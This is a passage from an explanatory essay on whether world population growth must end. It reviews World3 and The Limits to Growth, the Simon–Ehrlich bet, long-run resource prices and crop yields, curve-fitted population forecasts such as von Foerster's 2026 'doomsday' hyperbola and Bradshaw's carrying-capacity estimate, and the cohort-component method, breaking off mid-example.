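Murphy's critics have a reasonable case that income can grow without more energy use, since something like a song can become more valuable without using more energy. Their case doesn't extend to population, because each additional person needs food, warmth and shelter. If everyone lived on 485 watts from nuclear power and the population grew by 1% a year, their heat would reach the 1% allowance in about 570 years. Cutting each person's use to 100 watts, roughly what a body gives off, would delay this by only about 160 years. Population growth on Earth must therefore end, however inventive people are.

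Hunger, pollution or a preference for small families could stop growth long before the population reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling can't tell us when growth will end. If the world's population levels off at 10.2 billion and everyone uses 10 kilowatts, they will release about 100 terawatts of heat. That is less than a tenth of the 1% allowance, so heat would not be the reason growth stopped.

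## World simulations, and the record of prices and yields

Shortages and pollution could stop population growth long before heat does, and they affect one another. A fertiliser factory, for example, increases harvests but also burns fuel and pollutes rivers. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) simulated such connections for the whole world. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders. The book has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*.

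### How World3 works

World3, the team's computer model, follows five main stocks from 1900 to 2100: people, industrial capital (machines and factories), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops make population and industrial capital grow. More people have more children, who start having their own 15 to 30 years later. More factories make more machines, some of which equip new factories.

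Other loops slow growth. As the best ores run out, mining needs a larger share of the machines. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Farmland is limited, and intensive farming erodes it.

These effects come late in World3. A pollutant may take 20 years to make people ill, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement. Without such delays, the population could level off smoothly, as it does in Verhulst's equation. The team compared the delays to slow brakes on a car, which are safe only at low speed. Because population and industry grow quickly, they pass the level that resources can support before anything stops them. By then they have used up much of the stock they depend on, so they fall.

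The "standard run" assumes that people's values and the way the economy works stay as they were before 1970. In 1970, resources are still at 95% of their 1900 level, but they then shrink rapidly. Mining takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out machines, and industry declines. Farms and hospitals then run short of fertiliser, fuel and equipment. The population keeps growing until hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

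The team had assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Doubling the supply adds little time when use is growing. If use grows by 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 61 years, and twice as much lasts about 78. In the run with doubled resources, industry grows larger, and its pollution, rather than a shortage of resources, ends growth.

The team then tried adding other technologies, most of them from 1975.

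| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources run short |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material by three-quarters | Pollution |
| The same, with three-quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution, because industry grows fourfold |
| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
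| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once |

Growth ended before 2100 in every case. The team could avoid a collapse only by assuming that people also deliberately stopped the growth of population and industry.

The Club of Rome team insisted that none of these runs was a prediction. They considered each run valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would surely change their behaviour in a crisis. But they did forecast that without major changes, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century".

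### Comparing World3 with what happened

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The data ended between 2015 and 2020. A scenario with very rapid technological progress matched best, or tied for best, on seven variables. The scenario with doubled resources did so on six, the standard run on four and a deliberately stabilised world on three. In the top two scenarios, growth stops within about a decade of 2020, but only the one with doubled resources ends in collapse.

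Most of the simulated values were within 20% of the real ones, but the modellers had already adjusted World3 to fit data up to 1990, and Herrington scaled several of the data series to match the model in that year. The direction of change is a harder test. Over the last five years of data, food per person fell in all four scenarios but rose in reality. Industrial output per person had almost stopped growing in the standard run, but was still growing in reality.

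An earlier version of the model was less accurate on food. In the main scenario of the team's 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades. Actual food production per person has risen by about a tenth since 1994.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's settings so that its results matched data from the previous 50 years as closely as possible. This reduced the average error by 18%. The adjusted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run out.

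The improvement came partly from implausible settings. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116. The fit for food and human welfare worsened. Nebel and colleagues also saw early signs of decline in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which fell after 2019, and in the death rate, which rose in 2020. Both changes coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and by 2023 the index had passed its 2019 level. The world's population was still growing in 2026.

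Even a perfect match with the past would not show that a collapse is coming. Two copies of the desert town, with the same population and the same pumps but ten times as much old groundwater under one of them, would have identical histories until the smaller aquifer ran dry. Nobody could tell from population records alone which town was about to run short; they would have to measure the water. Similarly, World3's scenarios differ mainly in how many resources remain, how much damage pollution will do and how quickly technology will improve. These differences have little effect on the results before growth ends. Nebel and colleagues warn that their model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising.

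The biologist Christopher Bystroff's *Footprints to singularity* (2021) describes a similar simulation with much more specific forecasts. In the model, wild land supplies services that farming needs, such as fresh water and pollination, and growing human demand destroys that land. Bystroff ran the model a million times with different settings and kept the 184 runs that best matched population figures from 1970 to 2010. From these he predicted, with 80% confidence, that world population would peak between 2018 and 2023. He expected it to fall to between 2.1 and 6.6 billion by 2060. Although the model had matched most of the population record since 1500 to within 10%, its forecast of 7.2 to 7.6 billion people in 2020 was too low. There were nearly 7.9 billion that year, and 8.3 billion by 2026.

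### Earth4All: a peak without a collapse

The Club of Rome also supported a newer model, Earth4All, in which population falls mainly because people choose smaller families as they become richer. Callegari and Stoknes describe two scenarios in *The population boon*. If the economy develops much as it has over the past 50 years, population peaks at 8.8 billion around the middle of the century and falls to 7.3 billion by 2100. With enormous investment in education, health and ending poverty, it peaks at 8.5 billion around 2040 and falls to 6 billion.

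The plant scientist Jane O'Sullivan, who writes for a group concerned about overpopulation, thinks the population projections in both scenarios are far too low. She points out in *The imaginary world of Earth4All's low population projections* that births in sub-Saharan Africa fall from about 35 per 1,000 people a year to 6 by 2100 in the first scenario, and to about 2 in the second, which would mean well under one child per woman. The modellers had to set a minimum birth rate, because otherwise rising incomes would have reduced births almost to zero and humanity would have died out before 2300.

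She mainly objects to using income to predict fertility. She finds that richer countries have not reduced their birth rates any faster than poorer ones, and argues that small families help countries become rich more than wealth leads to small families. She thinks family planning programmes matter most, and worries that low projections will persuade governments not to fund them.

The population figures support her doubts about the projections. At the present growth of about 70 million people a year, the world will pass 8.5 billion in 2029, so for the population to peak at that level around 2040, growth would have to stop almost immediately. Her own explanation of falling fertility is too simple, since fertility in Matlab fell steeply even in the villages outside the programme. But the Gulf states are good evidence for her view that income alone doesn't bring small families.

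### What economists objected to

Economists attacked World3 from the start. Robert Solow argued that as a resource became scarce, its price would rise, so people would use less of it, look for more and develop substitutes. In World3, scarcity makes mining more expensive but does little to encourage alternatives. A group at the University of Sussex replied to the Club of Rome in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that the model's collapse could be postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving resource supplies, pollution control and farming by just 1 or 2% a year.

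The economist William Nordhaus, an uncle of the Breakthrough Institute's Ted Nordhaus, showed why steady improvement matters so much. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, asked how fast technology must improve to stop incomes from falling as the population grows and resources run down:

required improvement = (land's share + resources' share) × population growth + resources' share × depletion rate

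He put the shares of land and resources at 10% of total output each, population growth at 1% a year, and depletion at 0.5% of the remaining stock a year. To keep incomes from falling, technology must then improve by 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.25% a year. In developed countries it had improved by 1 to 2% a year. Incomes rise forever if the rate stays above the threshold and fall forever if it stays below, so the result depends on the assumption about technology. A one-off doubling of resources, like those the World3 team tested, only changes how long the decline takes.

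This calculation also assumes, optimistically, that people can always replace scarce resources with more labour and machines. William Nordhaus accepts that if the economy needs some minimum amount of a dwindling resource, it must eventually decline, even with perfect markets, because a high price can reflect a shortage but can't create more of the resource. His formula also lets the population grow by 1% a year forever, which the heat limit rules out. He concludes that only evidence about real economies can settle the question.

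The modellers replied that they had tested optimistic assumptions about technology. In one scenario of the 2004 version, technology improves by 4% a year once problems appear. The world avoids collapse, but paying for the technology eventually lowers living standards. They also argued that market responses take time and need capital and energy. Herrington adds that prices often fail to reflect damage, and that direct and indirect subsidies for fossil fuels amounted to 6.4% of world output.

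The collapse in World3 depends on limits to innovation that the modellers assumed instead of measuring, as the economists argued. The modellers were right that prices cannot steer people away from damage nobody pays for, but if resources have been getting scarcer, their prices should have risen.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. He thought shortages raise prices at first, but higher prices encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes, which usually leave everyone better off. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted the bet with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren.

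Ehrlich's side chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and imagined buying $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, but the metals' combined price fell by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

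Simon was right about those ten years partly because his timing was good. Metal prices in 1980 were still high after the boom of the 1970s, and a recession soon reduced demand. Tin became much cheaper after 1985, when an international agreement that had kept its price up collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later checked every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of the time. Ehrlich would easily have won a bet that started in 2000, because China's growth raised demand for metals faster than mines could expand.

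Ehrlich could win most of these bets even if metals became cheaper over the century, since a few steep falls can outweigh many small rises. Ten years is also too short to test either man's theory. A new mine can take more than a decade to open, so prices over ten years depend heavily on booms and recessions.

### Prices over a century

William Nordhaus compared American resource prices with wages from 1870 to 1989 to show how long people had to work to buy a given amount of each resource. Oil and coal became at least five times cheaper by this measure between 1880 and 1970. The prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6 to 2.4% a year over the last century of the data. The main exception was standing timber, whose price rose by 1.5% a year from 1910 to 1986.

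Malthus's theory implies that farmland should become more expensive relative to wages as a population grows. The American population nearly quadrupled between 1890 and 1989, yet the price of farmland fell relative to wages by an average of 0.8% a year.

Most of these declines stopped around 1970, and several prices then rose. The downward trend has resumed little since. Copper, for example, cost about $2,200 a tonne when Simon and Ehrlich made their bet and averaged nearly $10,000 in 2025. That is about 15% more after adjusting for inflation, but a tonne cost an average American worker roughly the same number of hours' pay at both times.

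The choice of comparison matters over longer periods too. Wages rise when technology improves anywhere in the economy, so a metal can become cheaper relative to wages even if mining it gets no easier. The economist David Jacks instead compared the prices of 40 commodities with consumer prices, and found that fuels and minerals have tended to become more expensive since 1900, while crops have tended to become cheaper. Mineral prices have risen too slowly to stop people from becoming richer, but the increase does mean that minerals are not getting steadily more abundant by every measure.

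### More grain from almost the same land

Food matters more to population than metals do. The table uses figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization.

| | 1961 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.1 billion | 8.1 billion | 2.6 times |
| Cereal harvest | 0.88 billion tonnes | 3.1 billion tonnes | 3.5 times |
| Land harvested for cereals | 650 million hectares | 735 million hectares | 1.1 times |
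| Yield per hectare | 1.35 tonnes | 4.2 tonnes | 3.1 times |

Higher yields account for most of the increase. They came from new varieties of wheat, rice and maize, more fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation. At 1961 yields, the 2023 harvest would have needed almost 1.6 billion more hectares, nearly the area of Russia.

Yields have increased in much the way Malthus expected, by a roughly constant 46 kilograms per hectare a year. That was an increase of more than 3% in 1961 but is about 1.1% now. Population now grows by less than 1% a year, so yields are still growing faster. If population grew by 1% a year and yields kept rising by 46 kilograms, population would be growing faster than yields within about a decade.

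The record shows that estimates based on the yields of 1961 would have been far too low. But the harvests since then may not be sustainable, since many of them depend on crossing planetary boundaries or draining aquifers.

### What prices leave out

Suppose that anyone in the desert town may pump groundwater for free, so water costs only what it takes to pump it. A better pump then makes water cheaper, even though the aquifer empties faster. If one person owned the aquifer, the owner would have reason to charge more as it shrank, or to save some water to sell later. Prices can therefore be a reasonable guide to the scarcity of copper, which has owners, but a poor guide to the state of the atmosphere, which nobody owns.

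Farmers pay for nitrogen fertiliser but usually not for the fish it kills downstream. Someone who burns coal pays for the coal, but in most places pays little or nothing for the warming it causes. Grain and fuel can therefore be cheap while doing serious environmental damage, and may even be cheap because their prices leave out that damage.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider tried to bet on this damage directly, offering Simon a new wager on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and not on the environmental conditions that might affect it. Temperature, carbon dioxide and life expectancy have all continued to rise.

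William Nordhaus estimated that market shortages and environmental damage would together leave world output in 2050 about 19% lower than if resources stayed as plentiful as in 1980. Growth would be 0.3 percentage points a year slower, about half of it because of costlier energy. Global warming would reduce output by only 2%. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig calculated in 2024 that one degree of warming could reduce world output by 12%, so Nordhaus's total may be much too low.

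William Nordhaus also considered a more dangerous kind of damage, which becomes catastrophic past some threshold. If doubling the carbon dioxide in the air were catastrophic, emissions could not stay above about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Burning fossil fuels alone now releases more than 10 billion. If people could never reduce emissions per unit of output, world output would have a fixed maximum, and more people would mean less for each. Nordhaus offered this only as an illustration. Solar panels and wind turbines already allow people to produce more with lower emissions, but owners of coal mines have little reason to switch unless governments make them pay for the damage.

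### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If invention has kept food and materials affordable, their future supply depends on how much work each invention takes. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of researchers in several fields with the progress those researchers made. They adjusted for researchers' pay, so that money spent on better-qualified people counted as extra effort.

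Research effort in the United States grew more than twentyfold after the 1930s, but productivity grew no faster. The percentage growth each researcher produced halved about every 13 years. Engineers kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on improving maize and soybean seeds increased roughly twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields rose no faster.

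How steeply each researcher's output has fallen depends on whether progress is measured by amount or by percentage. Cereal yields have been growing by a steady amount but a shrinking percentage. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity across the whole economy also tends to grow by constant amounts. Measured by amount, each researcher's output has fallen less steeply, but it has still fallen because many more people now work to produce each addition.

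Countries have made up for this by training more researchers and drawing on a growing world population. If progress requires research effort to double every 13 years, a world whose population has stopped growing can keep up only while it can raise the share of people in research. A shrinking population makes this harder still, as in Jones's Empty Planet.

Growth researchers have recently asked whether artificial intelligence could do the work of the missing researchers. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that machine research could expand so quickly that a century of technological progress might take less than a decade. In a 2026 paper, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expected a much slower acceleration, because the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. In their model, faster growth from automation adds only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060. A similar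 problem could arise in plant breeding, where a field trial takes a growing season however quickly a computer designs the plant. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power at four AI companies, and two versions of their model produced opposite results. In both Kremer's and Jones's equations, invention depends on how many people there are, but it will no longer do so if machines replace researchers.

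## Growth curves fitted to the population record

Kremer and Jones built their equations on assumptions about how people invent things. Other researchers have fitted a curve to the population figures alone and extended it into the future. They don't have to guess how much food or oil the world can supply, but many curves can fit the same figures closely and then diverge.

Verhulst fitted his logistic curve to Belgium's population and got a maximum of 6.6 million, though he was wary of the result, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up*. Belgium now has nearly 12 million people.

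### The hyperbola that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They reasoned that most animals compete with one another, but that people can communicate and so work together against natural hazards. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

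N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

N is the number of people and t is the year, so the term in brackets is the number of years left until the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The formula typically came within 7% of the estimates.

The exact day was a joke. The fit was uncertain by five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Von Foerster and his colleagues also joked that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". They seriously proposed cutting the birth rate by about half.

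| Middle of the year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But growth had by then been too slow to keep up with the formula for about twenty years. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% in 1977 and nearly 4% in 2000, while actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and then slowed. The population stayed ahead only because it had already built up a lead. A curve can therefore match the size of a population for decades after it has stopped matching the growth rate.

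The formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the world population, because this turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero in the year when N becomes infinite. From about 1700 to 2000 the points lay near a line that reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 growth was much slower. If the population had continued on its pre-1700 trend, it would now be about 0.8 billion.

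Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. That fits his explanation, but it also fits one in which the population grew for other reasons and each person burned more fuel.

After 2000 the points bend away from the line. To follow them, he changed the hyperbola. In its simplest form, his new curve is:

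N = 263 billion/√[(2030 − t)<sup>2</sup> + 32<sup>2</sup>]

Long before 2030, the 32 makes little difference, so the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root is zero, so the population is 263 billion divided by 32, or about 8.2 billion. Yakovenko gives the maximum as 8.23 billion.

Yakovenko argues that growth had to stop accelerating because a population can't keep changing much faster than a human lifetime. That is a plausible reason for growth to stop speeding up, but not for the population to shrink. In Kremer's model, for example, a population that reaches its maximum growth rate can keep growing at that rate. Yakovenko's curve declines because its squared term makes the years after 2030 mirror the years before it, so his formula gives the same population in 2062 as in 1998, about 5.8 billion.

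The physicist Sergei Kapitza had modified the hyperbola differently, so that the yearly increase peaks and the population then levels off. Yakovenko rejects this curve because it puts the peak in 2030, whereas the actual yearly increase has already peaked. This is a good argument against Kapitza's curve, but other curves could also bend after 2000 without falling as steeply as Yakovenko's.

The population has already passed his maximum. It was about 8.3 billion in July 2026, four years before the predicted peak. Different data explain only part of the gap. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' and put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. Adding about 70 million people a year gives 8.27 billion in 2026, which is still above his curve. The curve also predicted growth of only about 30 million in the past year.

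The fit is also looser than it looks on a graph covering 12,000 years. For 1950, Yakovenko's formula gives about 2.9 billion people, but the actual number was about 2.5 billion, according to Globaia's *The Great Acceleration*. Yakovenko says a delay of a decade or two wouldn't alter his main findings, but it would bring his forecast much closer to those of demographers who expect a peak later this century.

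### Growth rate plotted against population

Bradshaw and colleagues, who argue that the world has passed its sustainable population, calculated the population's growth rate, r, for every year from 1800 to 2023 and plotted it against the number of people alive, N. They found three phases.

| Years | Growth rate as the population rose | Variation a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | rose by about 0.4 percentage points per extra billion people | 49% |
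| 1950–1961 | no clear relationship | |
| 1962–2023 | fell by about 0.24 percentage points per extra billion people | 95% |

The first phase shows facilitation, which Bradshaw and colleagues attribute to technology, better living conditions and fossil fuels. The last phase looks like negative density feedback. With N in billions, its line is approximately:

r = 0.0285 − 0.0024N

Population growth stops when r is zero, at N = 0.0285 ÷ 0.0024, or about 11.9 billion. Allowing for uncertainty in the fitted line, Bradshaw and colleagues put the maximum at 11.66 to 12.40 billion. The equation is a version of Verhulst's, with a carrying capacity of 11.9 billion and a growth rate of 2.85% when the population is close to zero.

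In one check, adding random errors of up to 1% to the population figures widened the range only to between 11.6 and 13.4 billion. In another, fitting a separate line to each of seven regions and adding up the results gave 10.9 to 14.9 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 3.2 to 5.2 billion of that total and is the least certain part, because growth there has slowed only since 2010.

They also extended the line back to a population of zero, which gives a growth rate close to 3% a year, roughly the theoretical maximum for people if nobody died. This is weak support, because the line from the first phase gives a growth rate of almost zero when extended the same way, and the two lines can't both describe how a tiny population would grow.

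### When would the maximum arrive?

Bradshaw and colleagues say the population would reach its maximum between 2067 and 2076, but their own line implies a much slower approach to it. As the population approaches 11.9 billion, its growth rate approaches zero, so each year adds fewer people than the last. The table follows this line from 8.1 billion people in 2023.

| Year | Population | Yearly increase |
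|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.1 billion | 73 million |
| 2050 | 9.8 billion | 49 million |
| 2070 | 10.6 billion | 33 million |
| 2100 | 11.3 billion | 16 million |
| 2150 | 11.7 billion | 4 million |

On this path the population passes 11.66 billion, the bottom of their range, only in the 2130s. Their dates seem to come from assuming constant growth of 81 million a year from 2023, which would bring the population to 11.66 billion in 2067 and 12.40 billion in 2076, exactly the years they give. But growth would then have to stop suddenly, whereas on the fitted line it fades over more than a century.

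The journal version, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues' *Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity* (2026), also has a figure caption that dates the maximum to 2065–2074. The same dates appear in the abstract of an earlier draft, which accompanies the computer code in Bradshaw (2024), *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s*.

The line's close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the population has grown by a fairly steady 80 million or so people a year since 1962. Plotting the growth rate against population therefore gives much the same graph as plotting it against time. A straight line through growth rates plotted by calendar year fits about as well. This line falls from about 2.1% in 1962 to 0.9% in 2023 and reaches zero in the late 2060s, when the population would be about 10 billion. After that the population would shrink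 instead of levelling off.

So the same 60 years of data can give a maximum of 10 or 12 billion, depending on whether growth slows because there are more people or because of something else that has changed steadily over time. Women's education and access to contraception are two possibilities.

### Where the sustainable 2.5 billion comes from

Bradshaw and colleagues' main result is that the Earth can sustain only about 2.5 billion people. They derive this figure from the first phase, when growth was speeding up. The highest growth rate they found between 1800 and 1949 was 1.1%, in 1929–30, and they give the corresponding population as 2.47 billion.

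These numbers don't match. Only about 2.1 billion people were alive in 1930. The population reached 2.47 billion around 1949, at the end of the phase, when growth was slower. The 2.47 billion figure might instead come from extending the fitted line to 1.1%, but the middle of the range given for the slope would then give about 2.7 billion.

It is also hard to see why the first phase should reveal a limit. Its line slopes up, so more people always means faster growth and there is no maximum population, whereas the second phase's line slopes down and eventually reaches zero, which implies a maximum. In Cohen's equations, growth like that of the first phase occurs when people make room for others faster than they fill it. The end of such growth shows that something changed, but not that the population had begun to use up its resources.

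The choice of period also matters. Over the whole record, growth was fastest in 1962–63, when there were about 3.2 billion people. Bradshaw and colleagues leave that peak out because growth in the 1950s followed no clear pattern. But if the population at peak growth were a measure of sustainability, it isn't obvious why the higher peak should not count.

They support the 2.5 billion with a separate calculation using the ecological footprint, which stands at about 1.7 Earths. They set a target of half an Earth, which would leave a large margin for other species and for error:

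1.7 ÷ 0.5 = 3.4

8 billion ÷ 3.4 = 2.35 billion

The result is close to 2.47 billion only because of the target. A target of 0.7 Earths would give a sustainable population of 3.3 billion, and a target of one whole Earth would give 4.7 billion. All of these are below today's population, so the calculation supports the claim of overshoot if the footprint is a sound measure, but it doesn't provide independent evidence for 2.5 billion in particular. Bradshaw and colleagues also call their result "remarkably close" to an economic estimate that 3.3 billion people could live in comfort, though that estimate is a third higher.

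### Haubrock's criticisms

The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a comment on the paper in the same journal. Bradshaw and colleagues divided the comment into seven criticisms and answered each.

| Haubrock's criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Slower growth since the 1960s is what the demographic transition would produce, so it doesn't show that humanity has exceeded a carrying capacity. | The transition describes falling births and deaths without explaining them. The sudden change from faster to slower growth still needs a cause. |
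| A logistic model doesn't suit a population whose technology and society keep changing. | The model measures only the overall relationship, which has held for more than 60 years. Future changes could break it. |
| The world's total population is a poor measure of crowding and hides local differences. | Many countries lack reliable local data. Trade spreads shortages worldwide, and every region shows slowing growth. |
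| Population, temperature and emissions have all risen, so they will be correlated even if one doesn't cause another. | This is a known problem. The correlations support the main result but don't prove causation. |
| A "sustainable" population depends on value judgements. | It does, but any footprint target below one Earth implies that there are too many people. |
| The paper puts population ahead of institutions and technology. | Most research on the environment neglects population, and impact depends on population, consumption and technology together. |
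| The title overstates the evidence. | The title refers to a sustainable population, not a fixed physical ceiling. |

The first criticism matters most, because 11.9 billion is a carrying capacity only if crowding or scarcity is slowing growth. Bradshaw and colleagues agree that fertility has fallen since the 1960s while life expectancy has risen. Growth has therefore slowed because people are having fewer children, not because more are dying, as would happen in a simple food shortage.

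They reply that scarcity can slow growth without causing famine. Crowding, conflict or the cost of raising a child might lead people to have fewer children, and pollution might make it harder to conceive. This is possible, but people also have small families because they want careers, have access to contraception or see their friends doing the same. If all of these count as density feedback, almost any fall in fertility would confirm the theory, and the line would no longer be evidence about resources.

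The timing also supports Haubrock. Growth began to slow in 1962, eight years before Bradshaw and colleagues' date for the start of overshoot, so overshoot can't have started the slowdown. The sharpness of the change may partly reflect a rebound in births in China in 1962 and 1963, after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The rebound would have raised world growth just before its long decline.

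Differences between regions support the same conclusion. Growth began to slow by the early 1960s in Europe and North America, but not until 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. If trade exposes every country to the same shortages, as the reply argues, this gap of about 50 years is hard to explain. The regions where growth slowed first were also mostly richer and better able to buy food. Bradshaw and colleagues think the pattern reflects how intensively each region used fossil fuels to develop, but development could lower fertility through schooling, health care and paid work without any shortage.

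A shrinking population offers a better test. If crowding holds growth down, growth should recover when numbers fall. Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010, and the decline has sped up. This is evidence against a strong effect of crowding on births, although Japan is only one country and its cities remain crowded.

The reply to the second criticism is partly reasonable. A straight line can summarise 60 years of slowing growth without a theory of the cause. But extending the line for another century requires a reason to think the relationship will last, because the earlier phase ended after 150 years.

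The reply to the last criticism is less convincing because of how the result was publicised. The press release from Bradshaw's university, Flinders, is titled *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), and "breaking point" suggests a physical threshold. The project also received support from Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns for a smaller population. That is relevant to Haubrock's complaint about framing, though it doesn't make the calculations wrong.

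### A forecast that assumes its own crisis

In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) borrowed an equation from the physics of glass, where a small rearrangement of atoms can hasten or delay later ones. In their version for populations, each increase in numbers speeds up or slows down further growth, depending on the sign of one constant. They roughly matched 12,000 years of population estimates by changing that constant from one period to another.

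This flexibility makes the equation useful for describing past growth but unreliable for predicting future growth. With the parameter value that fits 1970 to 2023, the equation projects that the population will keep growing and reach 74 billion in 2260, which Zaccone and Trachenko call unsustainable. With the values that fit earlier periods, the projected population becomes infinite, possibly as early as 2053.

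They then imagined a crisis, such as a world war, a pandemic or sudden climate change, that makes the Earth's carrying capacity matter at once. They multiplied the growth rate by Verhulst's term:

1 − N/K

If the carrying capacity, K, is 2 billion and the population, N, is 8.1 billion, the logistic growth term 1 − N/K is 1 − 4.05, or −3.05. Growth that would have been about 1.3% a year becomes a decline that starts at about 4% a year and slows as the population shrinks. The population halves in roughly 30 years.

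The collapse depends on the carrying capacity of 2 billion. If it were 3 billion and the other values were unchanged, the population would take nearly 70 years to halve, more than twice as long. At 4 billion, halving would take about 280 years. At 5 billion, the population would never halve, because it would stop falling when it reached 5 billion. At 12 billion, it would keep growing.

Zaccone and Trachenko describe their figure as a deliberate worst case, and date the halving to 2064. They also say the decline would take 29 years, so the crisis would have to begin in 2035, but they assume it begins today. An earlier version of the paper made an assumption look like a finding by putting the date in its title, *2064 global population crisis scenario predicted by the most general dynamic model* (2025).

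Estimates as low as 2 billion usually refer to how many people could live comfortably without running down resources. A population above that level is in overshoot, but it need not start dying off immediately, as the desert town shows. In Zaccone and Trachenko's equation, the die-off does start immediately, with a net loss of about 330 million people in the first year. Even with no births that year, a loss that large would require about five times the usual number of deaths.

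Bradshaw and Brook (2014) simulated births and deaths under extreme scenarios and found that even with worldwide one-child policies and catastrophic loss of life, the population would probably still be 5 to 10 billion in 2100. Yakovenko's curve gives about 3.5 billion for that year, and Zaccone and Trachenko's crisis scenario gives fewer than 3 billion. Both models represent the population as a single number, so they leave out the momentum that comes from today's many young people.

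## Forecasts built from births and deaths

Demographers who forecast population track how many people are of each age. A country full of 20-year-olds will have many more births over the next decade than an equally populous country full of 60-year-olds, even if women in both have the same number of children over their lifetimes.

### Moving everyone forward a step

The standard technique is the *cohort-component method*. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. With five-year steps, it works like this:

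1. Divide the population by sex and into five-year age groups.
2. Multiply each group by the share of its members who will survive the next five years, and move the survivors up to the next group.
3. Multiply the number of women in each group of childbearing age by the birth rate at that age. Add up the births, and put the babies who survive in the youngest group.
4. Add people who will move in and subtract people who will leave. The world as a whole doesn't need this step.
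5. Repeat with the new population.

In 2015, for example, the world had 166.6 million men aged 55 to 59. Five years later it had 155.0 million aged 60 to 64, so 93% had survived, according to Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections*.

Forecasts of survival are fairly reliable, because everyone who will be over 30 in 2056 is already alive and death rates usually change slowly. Births are harder to forecast. Mistakes about them also compound, because if fewer girls are born than expected, there will be fewer women to become mothers 28 years later.

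### Why numbers keep growing

Suppose families in a town used to be large, so the town has 300 people under 28, 200 aged 28 to 55 and 100 aged 56 to 83. Everyone lives to 84. From now on, every 100 people have 90 children between them, or about 1.8 per woman.

| Years from now | Under 28 | 28–55 | 56–83 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 28 | 270 | 300 | 200 | 770 |
| 56 | 243 | 270 | 300 | 813 |
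| 84 | 219 | 243 | 270 | 732 |
| 112 | 197 | 219 | 243 | 659 |

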